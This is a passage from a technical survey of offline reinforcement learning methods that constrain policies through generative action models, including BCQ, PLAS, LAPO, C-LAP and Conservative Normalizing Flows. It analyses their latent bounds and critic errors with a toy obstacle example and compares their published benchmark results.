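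Clipping can prevent BCQ from choosing the action with the highest value. In the one-dimensional layout described earlier for the obstacle example, the decoder maps every z below 1.28 to the detour and every z above it to the shortcut. After clipping, z never exceeds 0.5, so all ten candidates are detours. Even if the critic values the shortcut at 7 and the detour at 5, BCQ takes the detour every time, as ACT does, because an adjustment of 0.05 is too small to turn a detour into the shortcut.

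In this layout, clipping removes shortcuts only if they are rare enough in the records. About 31% of draws from a standard normal distribution exceed 0.5, so if shortcuts made up less than 31% of the records, their boundary would lie beyond 0.5 and clipping would remove them all. If they made up 40%, the boundary would lie at 0.25, and clipping would leave their share at 40% because it moves draws above 0.5 to 0.5, which still decodes to a shortcut. Clipping also removes the unrecorded steering values that a continuous decoder produces around z = 1.28.

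This result can change with how the decoder maps latent values to actions. If the shortcut occupies the band between −0.126 and 0.126, clipping does not affect it, and each draw still has a 10% chance of producing it. The number of latent dimensions, J, also matters because the corners of the clipped region lie 0.5 × √J from the centre. For J = 2, which BCQ would use for a single steering value, this distance is 0.71, still below 1.28. For J = 14 it is 1.87, so a corner could still produce a rare action, although very few draws would land there.

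Clipping therefore tends to favour common actions, whether or not they are safe. Without it, ten draws would often include the rarer action too, and the choice between the two would depend only on the critic's estimates of reward.

### Guarantees for finite problems

The theory behind BCQ concerns a simpler algorithm for problems with finitely many states and actions. A table holds a separate estimate for every pair, and the constraint is exact:

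Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum covers only the actions a′ that the dataset records in s′.

Fujimoto and colleagues first show that, without this restriction, ordinary Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the optimal values of a different problem. In that problem, next states occur in the proportions found in the data, and an unrecorded action ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial value in the table. If steering into the obstacle is unrecorded and has an initial value of 9, no update changes that value, and the learner treats the collision as worth 9.

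The main theorem is that, with the restriction, the algorithm converges to the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs. This result requires a deterministic environment and a coherent dataset, meaning that every recorded next state either ends an episode or starts another record. A dataset of complete episodes is always coherent. Training must also keep sampling every record, with learning rates that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly (their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite).

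The learned policy therefore does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. It can do better by joining parts of different episodes, for example by following one driver to a junction and another driver from there. With unlimited experience of every state-action pair, the restriction excludes none of them, and the algorithm provably finds the optimal policy for the true problem.

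These guarantees concern only reward. In the obstacle example, the recorded actions have values of 5 and 7, so the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs takes the closed lane.

The proofs do not carry over to a CVAE with continuous states and actions. A continuous state rarely occurs twice, so a dataset usually contains one action for each exact state, and a strict constraint would leave no choice of action. The CVAE provides a choice by generalizing from actions taken in similar states, but it may generalize incorrectly. A neural critic does not store a separate value for each state-action pair as a table does, so updating one pair changes the estimates for others, and the convergence proof no longer applies. Coherence is also of little use once a small steering error has taken the vehicle to a state that is not in the dataset. The perturbation network also deliberately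 violates the constraint.

Ghasemipour and colleagues developed a theory closer to what BCQ does in practice. Their method, EMaQ, removes the perturbation network and takes the best of N actions drawn from a model of the behaviour policy. They prove for finite problems that N = 1 gives the value of the behaviour policy, that a larger N never gives a worse policy, and that the limit as N grows is the best policy within the support. They also prove that the policy's value falls short of that limit by at most γ/(1 − γ) times the largest value of Δ(s, N), the gap between the best supported action in a state and the expected best of N draws. In the obstacle example with unclipped draws, Δ is 2 × 0.9^N, or 1.8 for one draw and 0.7 for ten. The bound is loose, since γ/(1 − γ) is 99 for γ = 0.99, but it shows how the difficulty depends on the rarity of good actions.

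### Results on simulated robots

Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on three simulated walking robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with the same settings throughout. They used the three kinds of dataset from the DDPG experiments and a fourth made up of imperfect demonstrations. The fourth contained 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. They compared BCQ with DDPG, a version of DQN (deep Q-learning) for discretised actions, ordinary behavioural cloning, and a policy that sampled from BCQ's CVAE without a critic.

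| Dataset | BCQ against the policy that collected the data | BCQ against the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Matched or exceeded it | Best |
| Concurrent | Matched or exceeded it | Best |
| Imitation | Matched or exceeded it | Behind behavioural cloning |
| Imperfect demonstrations | Far exceeded it | Best |

BCQ was the only method to match or exceed the data-collecting policy in every case, and its value estimates were much more stable than those of DDPG and DQN. Behavioural cloning performed best on expert data, where departing from the demonstrations offers little gain. The results on imperfect demonstrations are the best evidence that the critic contributes. A policy that sampled from the same CVAE without a critic did poorly there, so BCQ's improvement must come from choosing among candidate actions and perturbing them.

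With slightly different settings, BCQ's value estimates on HalfCheetah's concurrent data sometimes became unstable after 750,000 or more training steps. Fujimoto and colleagues suspected that the CVAE had begun to produce actions unlike those in the data. BCQ still performed well in these runs. They attributed this to the part of the algorithm that resembles behavioural cloning. If most candidates are reasonable, choosing among them with a poor critic still usually gives a reasonable action.

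### More candidates and a better generative model

EMaQ tested whether BCQ needs the perturbation network. Ghasemipour and colleagues varied the number of candidate actions, N, from 5 to 400 on D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets. They mostly used an autoregressive model, which generates an action one dimension at a time. Five candidates were often enough for a large improvement. On HalfCheetah data from a random policy, choosing the best of five random actions at each step raised the return from 0 to about 2,000.

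EMaQ did best overall on some harder D4RL tasks, scored on a scale where 100 is expert performance. On one robot-kitchen dataset, it scored 74.6, against 69.3 for BCQ and 46.2 for behavioural cloning. In a small maze, EMaQ scored 91.0, behavioural cloning 59.0 and BCQ 25.5. BCQ did better at manipulating a pen with a robot hand, scoring 43.8 against EMaQ's 27.9. All the methods failed almost completely in the larger mazes. Ghasemipour and colleagues reported results for the best setting they found for each method on each dataset, so a user who doesn't test many settings in the environment would probably get lower scores.

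Despite the theorem, performance tended to fall as the number of candidates N rose on datasets that mixed data from a half-trained policy and a fully trained one. Ghasemipour and colleagues explain that a larger N makes the candidates more likely to include an out-of-distribution action with an erroneous value. If a generative model produces such an action once in a hundred draws, ten candidates include at least one about 10% of the time, and a hundred candidates about 63% of the time. If the critic overrates that action enough to score it highest, the policy takes it whenever it is sampled.

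This may also explain what happened when Ghasemipour and colleagues replaced the autoregressive model with a variational autoencoder. Used alone as policies, the two models performed almost identically. Inside EMaQ, the autoencoder did much worse, and its performance did not rise steadily with N. A flaw in the model can matter little when the policy samples at random but a great deal when it picks the highest-valued of N samples. Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude only that the choice of behaviour model needs more care, not that autoencoders are inherently inferior.

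Like the earlier BCQ, *Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling* (2022) selects among candidate actions from a behaviour model, and it notes its method's resemblance to EMaQ. PLAS keeps the CVAE but replaces the random draws with a policy trained to choose the latent.

### BCQ on human demonstrations

The data in Fujimoto and colleagues' experiments came from other learning algorithms. Mandlekar and colleagues compared BCQ with behavioural cloning on machine-generated and human data for simulated robot arms. The machine data came from snapshots of a reinforcement learning agent taken during training, most of which never completed the task. The human data came either from skilled operators or from six operators of varying skill. The only reward was for completing the task. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs.

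| Data | Task | Behavioural cloning | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated | Lift a cube | 65.3% | 91.3% |
| Machine-generated | Move a can | 64.7% | 75.3% |
| Skilled operators | Lift a cube | 100% | 100% |
| Skilled operators | Move a can | 95.3% | 88.7% |
| Skilled operators | Fit a nut on a rod | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Skilled operators | Pass a hammer between arms | 17.3% | 7.3% |
| Skilled operators | Assemble a frame and hang a tool | 29.3% | 0% |
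| Six operators | Lift a cube | 100% | 100% |
| Six operators | Move a can | 86.0% | 62.7% |
| Six operators | Fit a nut on a rod | 52.7% | 14.0% |
| Six operators | Pass a hammer between arms | 11.3% | 2.6% |

BCQ performed best on both machine-generated datasets but on none of the human ones. Each result comes from the best network saved during the run, as measured in the simulator, so poor selection of the final policy does not explain why BCQ did not win on the human datasets.

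For the human data, the table shows BCQ without its perturbation network, because including it made the results far worse. With skilled operators, the perturbation network reduced success from 100% to 72% on lifting the cube, from 88.7% to 8% on moving the can, and from 50% to 3.3% on fitting the nut. On machine-generated data it usually helped. One likely reason is that the machine data contains many variations on each action, so the critic is trained on examples of small adjustments. Skilled operators move more consistently, so the critic has to extrapolate to estimate an adjustment's effect. The can demonstrations also averaged 116 steps, long enough for small errors to build up.

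Mandlekar and colleagues then tested whether the critic was at fault. They replaced BCQ's CVAE with a mixture of Gaussians, the kind of model their behavioural cloning used, and matched the other settings. The two methods then differed at run time only in how they picked an action. Behavioural cloning sampled one at random from the model, while BCQ took the candidate with the highest estimated value. With data from skilled operators, behavioural cloning succeeded at moving the can 95.3% of the time and BCQ 32%. With data from all six operators, the rates were 86% and 12%. The CVAE version of BCQ did better than this one, so the CVAE alone does not explain BCQ's poor results.

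The reward may be part of the problem. When every demonstration eventually succeeds, a reward for completion distinguishes actions only by how soon they lead to success. With γ = 0.99, an action that saves one step has a value about 1% higher than one that doesn't, so a small error in the critic can reverse the ranking of the two actions.

Another experiment shows that this cannot be the whole explanation. One operator recorded two attempts from each of 100 starting positions, placing the can correctly in one and throwing it out of reach in the other. The rewards clearly distinguished the two, but BCQ succeeded only 44.7% of the time, against 64% for behavioural cloning, which ignores rewards. IRIS did best, at 75.3%. In IRIS, a CVAE proposes future states to aim for, a BCQ-style critic picks one, and a recurrent network that remembers recent observations produces the movements. Mandlekar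 and colleagues suggest that memory helps because a person's next movement depends on more than the current observation.

This experiment is also relevant to data that contains unsafe behaviour, because half of the demonstrations ended in a deliberate failure. Actions leading to failure were therefore well within the data's support and common enough for a CVAE to reproduce. BCQ had to rely on its critic to reject them, and the critic often did not, even though the reward marked every failure.

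## PLAS: learning a policy inside the latent space

BCQ's critic can only choose among the few actions decoded from random latents. PLAS (Policy in the Latent Action Space), which Zhou, Bajracharya and Held published in 2020, instead trains a network to choose the latent, which the CVAE's decoder turns into an action. The policy is still trained to maximize reward, but it can output only actions that the decoder can produce. This structure restricts the policy to the data without a penalty.

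### How the critic trains the policy

Training has two stages. In the first, the CVAE learns from the recorded states and actions, and its weights then stay fixed. In the second, a policy network with weights φ takes the state and outputs one number h for each latent dimension. A tanh function, which runs from −1 to 1, keeps the latent within bounds:

z = 2 tanh(h(s)),  a = f(s, z)

Every coordinate of z lies between −2 and 2, and the same state always gives the same action. The critic learns as in an ordinary actor-critic method, except that the next action in its target, r + γ Q(s′, f(s′, z′)), also comes from the decoder.

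The dataset contains no correct latents to imitate, so the policy's training signal comes from the critic through the chain rule:

∂Q/∂φ = ∂Q/∂a · ∂a/∂z · ∂z/∂φ

The first factor is the direction in which to change the action to raise the critic's estimate. The second uses the frozen decoder to convert this into a change in the latent, and the third converts that into a change in the policy's weights.

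Training a critic directly on latents would avoid the second factor. Akimov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Let Offline RL Flow*, a later system of the same kind, and got worse policies. *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (2026) describes how researchers have since extended the approach to diffusion and flow models, and its method also passes the gradient from an action critic through the generator. It argues that approximating a second critic over latents can limit performance when no new data is available.

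Learning can also stall where the decoder is nearly flat. Take a smooth version of the obstacle decoder, f = 0.8 tanh(4(z − 1.28)), which gives the detour for most latents and the shortcut for those well above 1.28. Its slope is 3.2 at z = 1.28 but only about 0.0005 at z = 0, so a policy that starts near z = 0 gets almost no gradient. The small gradient it does get points away from the shortcut, because an accurate critic's values fall towards the collision before they rise again. The policy therefore stays on the detour, which has a value of 5, although the shortcut has a value of 7. A policy that starts at z = 1.8 stays on the shortcut. BCQ would compare the two actions directly if it sampled both, whereas gradient ascent compares only neighbouring actions. In a real network, updates for other states also shift this latent, so the outcome is hard to predict.

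With a bound of 2, PLAS can still choose the shortcut, which BCQ's clipping at 0.5 removed in this layout. PLAS can therefore take the closed lane every time if it learns to do so in training.

### Penalties on distance from the data

Before PLAS, methods such as BEAR and BRAC (Behaviour Regularized Actor Critic) left the policy free to output any action and discouraged departures from the data. In general form, they maximise

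Q(s, a) − α D(π, behaviour policy)

where D measures the difference between the two distributions of actions and α sets the weight of the penalty. Zhou and colleagues object that such penalties constrain the wrong thing or constrain it unreliably. With the KL divergence, the policy pays for changing how often it takes recorded actions, so always taking the shortcut is expensive even though the shortcut is in the data.

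BEAR uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of actions by their average similarity:

MMD² = E k(a, a′) − 2 E k(a, b) + E k(b, b′)

Here a and a′ come from the policy, b and b′ come from the data, and k is a similarity that equals 1 for identical actions and falls towards 0 with distance. Suppose k = exp(−d²/2w²), where d is the distance between two actions and w is the width of the similarity. With w = 1, always taking the detour gives an MMD² of 0.01, always steering at 0, which causes a collision, gives 0.42, and always taking the shortcut gives 1.17. A limit of 0.5 would therefore permit the collision and forbid the shortcut, because 0 is closer to most of the data than the shortcut's +0.8 is. With w = 0.1, the shortcut correctly gets a lower MMD² than the collision, but the difference is small (1.62 versus 1.82).

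In *LASER*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2026) also conclude that, among current methods, KL penalties can be too restrictive, while MMD penalties may still allow out-of-distribution actions. They add that α needs tuning for each task and dataset. PLAS has no α and does not penalize the policy based on how often it takes a recorded action. It instead bounds the latent, and that bound also needs tuning.

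### Whether likely latents give likely actions

PLAS relies on the CVAE's training, which makes the recorded actions probable when latents are drawn from the prior. A latent that is likely under the prior should therefore decode to an action that is likely in the data, so a policy that keeps to latents with high prior density should choose actions within the dataset's support.

Zhou and colleagues claim this only in expectation over latents drawn from the prior, which guarantees little about any single latent. The policy searches for the latent with the highest estimated value, so it will find a bad one whenever the critic overestimates the value of the resulting action.

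*Latent-Variable Advantage-Weighted Policy Optimization for Offline RL* (2022), which introduced LAPO, a successor to PLAS, tested the claim on a small example. The data were two equal clusters of numbers, around −10 and +10, and the model had two latent dimensions. Of 5,000 latents drawn from a normal distribution cut off at ±2, only 19 decoded to values between −5 and 5, where there was practically no data. The paper's appendix concludes that such outputs are possible but have little effect on the method.

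That conclusion holds better for random sampling than for optimisation. At a rate of 19 in 5,000, ten random draws include a bad latent less than 4% of the time. But the 19 latents lay along a line separating the two clusters' regions, and a policy that moves gradually from one region to the other must cross it. If the critic has a false peak there, the policy will stop on it. In the obstacle example, a critic that values the collision at 9 holds the latent at about z = 1.28. The prior's density there is still 44% of its maximum, so any bound that excludes the collision also excludes the shortcut beyond it.

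Even with a perfect decoder, the critic can be wrong about actions inside the support. Zhang, So and colleagues showed this with a simulated agent that had to reach a target on the far side of a wall. Their latent policy stayed within bounds but became nearly deterministic and settled on a false maximum of the critic, and the agent got stuck at the wall. The agent reached the target once they added a reward for entropy, which keeps the policy's latents spread out.

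For a fixed critic, their best latent policy has a density proportional to exp(Q/α) over the permitted region, where α is now the weight on entropy. The remedy brings back some of the preference for common actions that PLAS was meant to avoid. If the latent prior is uniform and the decoder reproduces the data exactly, the detour fills 90% of the region. Each action's probability is then proportional to its probability under the behaviour policy times exp(Q/α), which is the solution under a KL penalty. With α = 1, the policy takes the shortcut 45% of the time, as before.

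### The corners of the box

A limit of ±2 seems cautious in one dimension, where a normal draw falls within two standard deviations of its mean about 95% of the time. But PLAS, like BCQ, uses twice as many latent dimensions as action dimensions, so it uses 12 for a simulated robot with six motors.

In 12 dimensions, the permitted latents form a box with 4,096 corners, each 2 × √12, or about 6.9, from the centre. A typical draw from the prior is about √12, or 3.5, from the centre. The prior's density at distance r is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so it is lower at a corner than at a typical draw by a factor of exp((48 − 12)/2) = e¹⁸, about 66 million. Only about three draws in a million fall as far out as a corner. The decoder has had almost no training there, and the ELBO does not determine what it produces.

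The box also excludes latents that the prior covers. All 12 coordinates of a draw from the prior lie within ±2 with probability 0.954¹², or 57%, so 43% of draws fall outside the box.

If the critic's estimate keeps rising or keeps falling along each latent coordinate, its highest value in the box is at a corner, so optimisation tends to push the policy there. The tanh function then makes it hard to return, because its slope shrinks near the bound. At z = 1.9 the slope is a tenth of its value at the centre, so a correction from the critic has a tenth of the effect.

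Akimov and colleagues criticise the bound on similar grounds. It is meant to keep the policy from exploiting latents that decode to out-of-distribution actions, but it also excludes some actions that the dataset contains. They point out that the best value for the bound differed between the locomotion datasets in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. Finding that value requires testing several trained policies in the environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

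Their alternative uses a normalising flow, an invertible network, with latents distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. The policy can then use the whole latent space, because training covers the corners as well as the centre. They report better learning curves than PLAS on nine locomotion datasets, with three training runs each, and the best result in two of three mazes. Their method also trains the policy by a different rule, so this comparison does not measure the effect of the uniform latent alone.

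### Physical and simulated robots

Zhou and colleagues tested PLAS on simulated control tasks and on a physical robot that had to manipulate a deformable object. They report that PLAS performed competitively on different types of dataset and outperformed methods with explicit constraints.

The appendix to *LAPO* includes an independent run of PLAS on the D4RL datasets. The figures below are averages of its scores over Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where 100 is expert performance. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) lowers the critic's estimates for unfamiliar actions and does not use a generative model.

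| Source of the data | Behavioural cloning | BCQ | PLAS | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 1.9 | 5.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Half-trained policy | 44.7 | 59.1 | 57.3 | 67.8 |
| Fully trained policy | 80.3 | 90.8 | 103.5 | 99.5 |

PLAS did best on expert data, where imitating the data is already a good strategy. Its lead on random data comes mostly from one robot, HalfCheetah, where it scored 26.5 against 2.3 for BCQ. On data from a half-trained policy, it scored about the same as BCQ and well below CQL. The decoder can only produce that policy's actions and interpolations between them, and PLAS may miss good actions that are rare in the data. LAPO was designed to address this weakness.

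PLAS has an optional perturbation layer, which adds a small learned adjustment to the decoded action, as BCQ does. The layer should help most when the recorded actions are mediocre but varied, because better actions may then lie just outside the data. On narrow expert data, it is more likely to hurt performance, as BCQ's perturbation network did on skilled human demonstrations.

### How long to train the autoencoder

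Because PLAS freezes the CVAE after the first stage, the actions available to the policy depend on when that stage stops. Standard implementations use a fixed number of steps. In the workshop paper *PLASDecoupledCVAE*, Hasan, Biedenkapp and Awad (2026) instead stopped when the reconstruction loss levelled off. They compared average losses over successive windows of training and ended the stage after two consecutive checks showed a relative improvement below a threshold. The threshold was 3% for 5,000-step windows, 6% for 10,000-step windows and 10% for 15,000-step windows.

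They also trained the CVAE on only the better half of the episodes, ranked by reward, variety and success, while the policy and critic learned from all of them. Another version used this selection with a fixed number of steps, to separate the effects of the two changes. The data came from simulated tasks with the Fetch robot arm, half of it from an expert and half from an earlier stage of the expert's training. The table gives average episode rewards, where values closer to zero are better.

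| Task | Standard PLAS | Selected data, fixed length | 3% threshold | 6% threshold | 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | −24.4 | −24.7 | −23.9 | −19.1 | −19.6 |
| Push a block | −8.3 | −9.1 | −8.6 | −8.2 | −8.5 |
| Slide a puck | −23.1 | −23.5 | −22.4 | −21.0 | −23.0 |
| Pick and place | −13.1 | −13.0 | −12.4 | −13.1 | −12.1 |

The largest gain was 21.92%, on reaching, with the 6% threshold. That threshold was also best for pushing and sliding, though the gain on pushing was tiny. A 10% threshold was best for picking and placing. Selecting the data without changing the stopping rule did not help on three of the four tasks.

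A lower reconstruction loss did not guarantee a better policy. On the reaching task, the 3% threshold gave a loss of 0.0023 and a reward of −23.9, while the 6% threshold gave a higher loss of 0.0058 but a better reward of −19.1. On each of the other three tasks, the best policy used a CVAE with a higher loss than the one in standard PLAS. Hasan and colleagues suggest that moderate training may constrain the policy enough without restricting the latent space too much. It may also be that the reconstruction loss measures the decoder's accuracy only at the codes the encoder assigns to recorded actions, while the policy can choose other codes.

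The evidence for either explanation is weak. Hasan and colleagues ran no significance test, and they trained only one policy per setting, so the spread they report comes from repeated tests of the same policy. The improvement on reaching is about five times that spread, but the improvement on sliding is smaller than the spread, and a second training run might reverse the order.

### C-LAP: modelling states and actions together

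PLAS models the actions that go with a state but not their effects. *Constrained Latent Action Policies for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Alles, Becker-Ehmck and colleagues, 2024) introduces C-LAP, which models both by learning the joint distribution of observations and actions over time. One part of the model compresses observations into an internal state and predicts the next state and the reward. Another encodes each action as a 12-dimensional latent and decodes that latent given the state. The policy then trains on short imagined sequences, usually five steps long, in which the latents it outputs determine what happens next.

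C-LAP learns the prior over latents as well, so its mean μ(s) and standard deviation σ(s) depend on the state. The policy outputs a number u between −1 and 1 for each dimension, and the latent is

z = μ(s) + c · u · σ(s)

where c sets the width of the permitted region, like the 2 in PLAS. Alles and colleagues chose c for each dataset from 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. They argue that if the imagined actions stay within the data's support, states outside the data are hard to reach. Errors in the predicted states can still build up, which is one reason to keep the sequences short.

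In their experiments on the Walker2d datasets, changing c, which sets the width of the box, between 0.5 and 3 had only a minor effect, except on the most varied dataset. With c = 3, the corners of the box lie 10.4 standard deviations from the centre, further out than in PLAS, so at least on this robot the corners seem to do less damage than their distance might suggest. Training collapsed at c = 10 and without any bound, which shows that a large enough box does cause harm.

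Alles and colleagues compared C-LAP on D4RL with their own implementation of PLAS and with MOBILE. MOBILE also trains on imagined sequences, but it penalises actions when an ensemble of models disagrees about their value. Scores in the table are averages over the same three robots, or over four mazes in the last row.

| Dataset | PLAS, as first published | PLAS, rerun | MOBILE, rerun | C-LAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
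| Training record up to half-trained level | 34.0 | 52.9 | 81.7 | 73.4 |
| Half-trained policy | 39.0 | 60.4 | 88.2 | 73.0 |
| Half-trained and expert policies mixed | 99.1 | 82.5 | 109.5 | 104.5 |
| Expert policy | not reported | 100.3 | 65.5 | 106.4 |
| Mazes | about 35 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 69.7 |

Alles and colleagues list the original PLAS's maze scores as 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.0 beside normalised scores of up to 81.3. The PLAS scores are raw rewards, where 1 means reaching the goal, so on the normalised scale they are about 70, 50, 20 and 0. C-LAP still leads by a large margin in the mazes, but PLAS did much better than the listed scores suggest. The original and rerun PLAS results also differ widely on other tasks. On Hopper's mixed data, the original score was 111.0 and the rerun gave 55.7, so a comparison with PLAS depends heavily on whose implementation is used.

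C-LAP beat the rerun of PLAS on every dataset, but MOBILE scored higher than C-LAP where much of the data came from half-trained policies. With camera images as input, C-LAP averaged 58.8 over eight datasets, against 31.5 for the best earlier method tested. An earlier method scored higher on the two most varied of these datasets in the paper's table, although Alles and colleagues describe C-LAP as superior on all eight.

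They left out datasets of purely random actions because these are hard for a generative model of actions to learn from. On narrow expert data, even an untrained policy earns a high reward with C-LAP and PLAS, because almost any permitted latent decodes to an expert's action. If the dataset were full of unsafe behaviour, an untrained policy would reproduce that just as readily.

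## Three repairs to the latent: rare good actions, gaps between actions, and an ignored latent

BCQ and PLAS can choose only among the actions that their CVAE produces, so its faults limit both methods. A plain CVAE gives little of its latent space to rare actions, even when those actions earn high rewards. Its decoder can produce actions that fall between two recorded actions, and its output is unpredictable for latents that training never covered. In some training runs, the decoder ignores the latent. Researchers have proposed remedies for these faults, with varying success.

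### LAPO: giving good actions more weight

The ELBO counts every record equally, so a model can score well while reproducing rare actions badly. LAPO multiplies each record's ELBO by a weight that grows with the quality of the action:

ω = exp(A(s, a)/λ),  A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the value of the state under the current policy, so the advantage A is positive when the recorded action is better than what the policy would do on average. The temperature λ sets how strongly the weights favour good actions. This is advantage-weighted regression with a CVAE in place of the usual Gaussian. As in PLAS, a latent policy then picks a bounded z to maximise the critic's estimate.

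The weights depend on the critic, the critic on the latent policy, and the latent policy on the decoder, so LAPO trains them in turn. All weights start at 1, as in an ordinary CVAE. Each round has five steps:

1. Update the encoder and decoder on the weighted ELBO.
2. Update the critic, taking the next actions from the latent policy and the previous round's decoder.
3. Recompute the weights from the new critic.
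4. Update the latent policy to raise the critic's estimate of the decoded action.
5. Copy the new decoder for use in the next round.

In the obstacle example with λ = 1, these weights raise the shortcut's share of the data from 10% to 45%, the same share as under a KL constraint of that strength. The boundary between the two routes in the one-dimensional layout moves from z = 1.28 to 0.12, so BCQ's clipping at 0.5 would no longer remove the shortcut. But the shortcut is unsafe because it runs through a closed lane, and LAPO makes it more common because it is fast. LSPC, a later method, instead fits its autoencoder to actions with low safety cost.

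*LAPO* illustrates the method with a very similar problem. An agent can pass an obstacle on the left for a reward of 1 or on the right for a reward of 10, and any action in between earns nothing. Most of the recorded actions go left. *LAPO* compares the method with others, including Advantage Weighted Actor Critic (AWAC), which uses the same kind of weights without a latent.

| Policy | Average reward over 1,000 samples |
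|---|---|
| AWAC with one Gaussian | 2.43 |
| AWAC with a mixture of Gaussians | 4.39 |
| PLAS, latents drawn from the prior | 1.03 |
| PLAS, latent policy | 1.00 |
| LAPO, latents drawn from the prior | 4.24 |
| LAPO, latent policy | 10.00 |

If we ignore actions in the gap, an average of 1.03 means that PLAS's CVAE turned right in only 0.3% of draws. The latent policy had almost no right turns to choose from, and it settled on the left. *LAPO* states that BCQ fails here too but gives no figure. At a rate of 0.3%, ten draws would include a right turn only about 3% of the time. Weighting raised the share of right turns to about 36%, and LAPO's latent policy then turned right every time.

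### Results on mixed datasets

The main experiments used 12 simulated datasets that mix behaviours with different aims. In the walking datasets, for example, only a third of the data came from the task the robot had to learn. Each row of the table averages the published scores for three datasets, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) trains its critic without evaluating actions that are not in the dataset.

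| Datasets | BCQ | PLAS | AWAC | IQL | CQL | LAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking forward, backward or jumping | −14.0 | −1.4 | 38.3 | −21.5 | 68.9 | 72.2 |
| Mazes, simple agent | 19.6 | 43.7 | 56.6 | 49.5 | 14.0 | 154.1 |
| Mazes, four-legged robot | 24.7 | 5.7 | 24.1 | 63.4 | 9.9 | 79.6 |
| Kitchen tasks, robot arm | 12.7 | 31.7 | 1.4 | 49.6 | 2.4 | 56.4 |

LAPO had the best score on nine of the 12 datasets. *LAPO* reports an average improvement of 49% over the next best method, which matches the average ratio of LAPO's score to the best competing score across the datasets. In two of the mazes this ratio was about three, and without them the average improvement would be about 17%.

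On data from a single half-trained policy, where PLAS had trailed CQL, the weighting made little difference. LAPO averaged 59.5 over the three walking robots, compared with 57.3 for PLAS. Weighting helps when some actions in the dataset are much better than the common ones, and data from a single policy may contain few such actions.

In further tests that removed parts of the method, drawing latents from the prior instead of training a latent policy lowered performance only slightly on two walking datasets with plenty of relevant data, but greatly in two mazes where good data was scarce. Removing the bound on the latent made performance significantly worse on all four datasets tested. Weighting therefore does not prevent poor performance when latents fall far outside the region where the decoder was trained.

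### Actions decoded into the gap

Bounding the latent does not exclude every bad action, because some lie between two well-trained regions. To see how often a decoder produces them, take a slightly steeper version of the smooth obstacle decoder used for PLAS:

f(z) = 0.8 tanh(5(z − 1.28))

The vehicle steers between −0.4 and 0.4, near the obstacle, when z is within 0.11 of 1.28. A standard normal draw falls in this interval about 3.9% of the time, so a policy that draws z once has that chance of taking a dangerous action. With ten draws, as in BCQ but without clipping, the chance that at least one produces a dangerous action is about 33%.

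A steeper curve narrows the interval in proportion, but the 5 would have to rise to about 190 to bring the rate down to one draw in a thousand. Trained decoders can do better than the example. In the small test described earlier, with clusters at −10 and +10, 19 of 5,000 latents (0.4%) fell in the gap.

LAPO's weights can make the problem worse by moving the boundary towards the centre of the prior, where draws are more frequent. With λ = 1 and the same steepness, 8.7% of draws would fall near the obstacle. BCQ's clipping, which excludes the gap at z = 1.28, would not exclude it at z = 0.12.

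### A normalising flow with a bounded latent

Akimov and colleagues, who criticised PLAS's bound on the latent, also showed that a model without one can produce outputs unlike its training data. They trained a normalising flow to map normally distributed latents onto two interleaving half-circles, and it reproduced the shapes well. As they multiplied the latents by larger factors, more of the outputs fell outside the shapes.

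Their method, Conservative Normalizing Flows (CNF), replaces the CVAE with a flow conditioned on the state. Because a flow is invertible, it needs no separate encoder, and its training can maximise the exact probability density of each recorded action:

log p(a|s) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂a|

Here z is the latent that corresponds to action a. The second term is high where the flow maps a large volume of latents to a small region of actions. CNF's latent distribution is uniform between −1 and 1, and a tanh function keeps the latent in that range, so the first term is constant. The latent has as many dimensions as the action, which is half as many as in PLAS.

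CNF trains its latent policy to reproduce recorded actions, with a loss equal to the weighted distance between the recorded and decoded actions:

exp(A(s, a)/λ) · |a − â|

where â is the decoded action. With one steering dimension, the best choice is the weighted median. In the obstacle example, λ = 1 leaves 45% of the weight on the shortcut, so the policy takes the detour. With λ = ⅓, the setting for the walking robots, the shortcut has 98% of the weight and the policy takes the closed lane. At about λ = 0.91 the weights balance, and the collision at 0 has the same loss as either route, just as for ACT with evenly split data.

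CNF averaged 81.9 on nine D4RL locomotion datasets, against 77.3 for IQL, 76.2 for AWAC and 57.8 for PLAS, and had the highest score on seven of them. Much of its lead over PLAS comes from two datasets on which PLAS scored about 3. On the other seven, CNF averaged 80.9 and PLAS 73.4. In the mazes with the simple agent, CNF beat LAPO's published scores on the medium layout (155.9 against 142.8) and the large one (212.8 against 200.6), but scored 62.9 against LAPO's 118.9 on the smallest.

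On HalfCheetah data, CNF's training rule with PLAS's autoencoder performed about as well as PLAS, so the rule alone does not account for the improvement. A flow with an unbounded normal latent fitted the data almost exactly as well as one with a uniform latent, but the policy trained on it was much worse. A good fit evidently does not protect a policy that can leave the trained part of the latent space. On Walker2d, clipping the normal latent helped, but the best limit was 3, 2 or 1 depending on the dataset, and the uniform latent did better on all three.

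When the data form separate clusters, a policy with a bounded latent can still produce actions outside the training distribution, although Akimov and colleagues expect the bound to prevent this. A flow is continuous, so a path from latents that produce the detour to latents that produce the shortcut passes through some that produce the collision. Training penalises this only weakly. If 3.9% of the probability lies in the gap between the clusters, moving it to the recorded actions raises the average log-density by 0.04 nats.

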